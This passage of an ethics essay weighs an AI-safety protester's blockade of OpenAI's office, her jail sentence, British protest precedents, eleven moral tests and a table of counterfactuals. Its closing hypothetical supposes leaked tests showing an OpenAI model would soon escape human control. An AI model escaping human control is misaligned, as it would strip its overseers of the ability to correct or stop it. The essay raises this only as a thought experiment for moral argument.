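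Kaufmyn met this standard. She told reporters before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences, and she reported to jail. Afterwards she said that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", and her lawyer planned to challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI, but both are compatible with accepting punishment. Her two co-defendants look worse, since Kirchner missed a hearing and disappeared, and police arrested Reichstadter for allegedly defying a similar order.

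### Should sincere motives lighten the sentence?

A sincere protester is usually less blameworthy than someone who trespasses to steal, but she may be more likely to trespass again because she thinks she was right. An employee who is shut out loses the same morning whatever the protester's motive. A judge also shouldn't give shorter sentences to protesters whose causes he likes. He can avoid this by giving credit for conduct, such as acting openly, avoiding violence and waiting for the police, rather than for a protester's opinion of AI.

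Lord Hoffmann, a senior British judge, described a bargain along these lines in a 2006 case about Iraq war protesters. Protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalties, and in return the police and courts act with restraint and take conscientious motives into account.

British courts have since tested that bargain. In 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison for planning to disrupt the M25. The next year the Court of Appeal reduced all five sentences and held that conscientious motives remain relevant to blame, but the longest was still four years, about a hundred times Kaufmyn's 14 days. The M25 protesters caused far more disruption than Kaufmyn, and the four activists sentenced for the raid on Elbit Systems did serious damage, so a British court might not have treated Kaufmyn so harshly.

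Khan (2026), writing on behalf of a human rights group in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment. A week in jail is a mild sentence by British standards, but it is hard to see what it added. Community service and a stay-away order would have punished the offence and protected OpenAI's staff. A judge could reply that a protester who had refused an easy compromise with the police might not take community service seriously.

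### The act judged by the earlier tests

Judging Kaufmyn by what people learned later would be unfair. In February 2025 she couldn't cite Anthropic's warnings to investors, and nobody could tell her to wait for Bernie Sanders's bill. The numbering below matches that of the questions at the start.

1. **The wrong.** If the risk of extinction is substantial, OpenAI was imposing it on people without their consent, which is a grave enough injustice. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will see only a dispute about policy. In jail Kaufmyn also complained about surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza, and those complaints would need a separate justification.

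2. **The evidence.** Surveys of experts and Altman's own remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" were good enough evidence for a short blockade. Kaufmyn later spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. She would need stronger evidence for that timing, but a short blockade didn't depend on it.

3. **Last resort.** The 2023 letter asking for a pause had failed, California's governor had vetoed a strong safety bill, and Congress was not considering a ban. That was enough to justify a brief act to get attention, but not an attempt to close the company. The police offer divides people further: those who think a picket on the pavement would have carried the same message will say that she should have moved, while those who think the doorway was part of the message may excuse her for staying.

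4. **Proportionality.** The blockade cost some police time and probably kept few people from work, since the offices were closed. It brought publicity, but not much of it. When Stop AI held a press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial was due to start, only one news outlet came. The act passes because it did so little harm, even though it also seems to have done little good.

5. **Democracy.** People who think Congress had simply not considered superintelligence can see the sit-in as a request for a hearing. People who think its inaction was a deliberate choice to let the companies proceed will say that Kaufmyn put her own judgement above everyone else's. The first view is more plausible for February 2025, but it doesn't support Stop AI's wish to keep blocking the doors whatever voters decided.

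6. **Persuasion or coercion.** Kirchner said that he wanted to stop the work, which is a coercive aim, but locking an empty office could only send a message. Someone who judges protesters by what they are trying to do will condemn the blockade more than someone who judges by the pressure they actually apply.

7. **The private target.** OpenAI was building the technology that the protesters feared, so its door was a reasonable place to protest. Kaufmyn has since turned her attention to San Francisco's City Hall because, she says, legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. She could have begun there, though the city can't ban superintelligence by itself.

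8. **The researchers.** The blockade passes easily, because the protesters sat at a company's door and didn't single out any employee. Kirchner's later talk of abandoning non-violence doesn't make Kaufmyn responsible for a threat she had not made.

9. **Hunger strikes.** The question doesn't arise, since nobody stopped eating.

10. **Property.** The police cut the protesters' own chain, and the prosecutors didn't charge Kaufmyn with damaging anything.

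11. **The nuclear record.** Larger blockades of weapons laboratories didn't stop the work inside them. That is a reason not to expect much from one chained door, but it doesn't make a single attempt to get attention wrong.

Sitting down at OpenAI's door was therefore defensible for someone with good evidence of a substantial risk, but staying after the police had offered the protesters the pavement instead was much harder to defend. Someone who is confident that the risk is tiny should think neither was justified, although she could still think jail was too harsh.

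A juror could think Kaufmyn was right to sit down and still convict her, because the juror has promised to apply the law and the necessity defense is much narrower than moral justification. An OpenAI employee could likewise respect her sincerity and still want the police to remove her.

### If the facts had been different

| Changed fact | Verdicts that move | Verdicts that stay |
|---|---|---|
| The chain blocks a fire exit while people are inside | Proportionality fails, because a fire could kill them. The legal defence becomes weaker too, and a heavier sentence is reasonable. | The wrong and the evidence of it |
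| The blockade lasts a week | Proportionality, democracy and coercion all fail on the evidence she had. Hundreds of employees would lose several working days, and she could no longer say that she only wanted attention. | The wrong, and the choice of company |
| The police don't offer the pavement | Last resort becomes easier to pass, and the strongest criticism of her conduct disappears. | Necessity probably still fails in court, since she could lobby or sue |
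| The evidence is much stronger | The wrong becomes clear to nearly everyone, and a longer blockade could be proportionate if it would help. | A blocked fire exit is still indefensible |

Stronger evidence would make the most difference, but it would have to show both that the danger was real and that the blockade could reduce it. Suppose an engineer had leaked tests showing that one of OpenAI's models would probably escape human control within days. Kaufmyn would then have faced an emergency and had far less reason to wait for Congress. But if the model was running in a data centre in another state, chaining an office door in San Francisco would not have stopped it.
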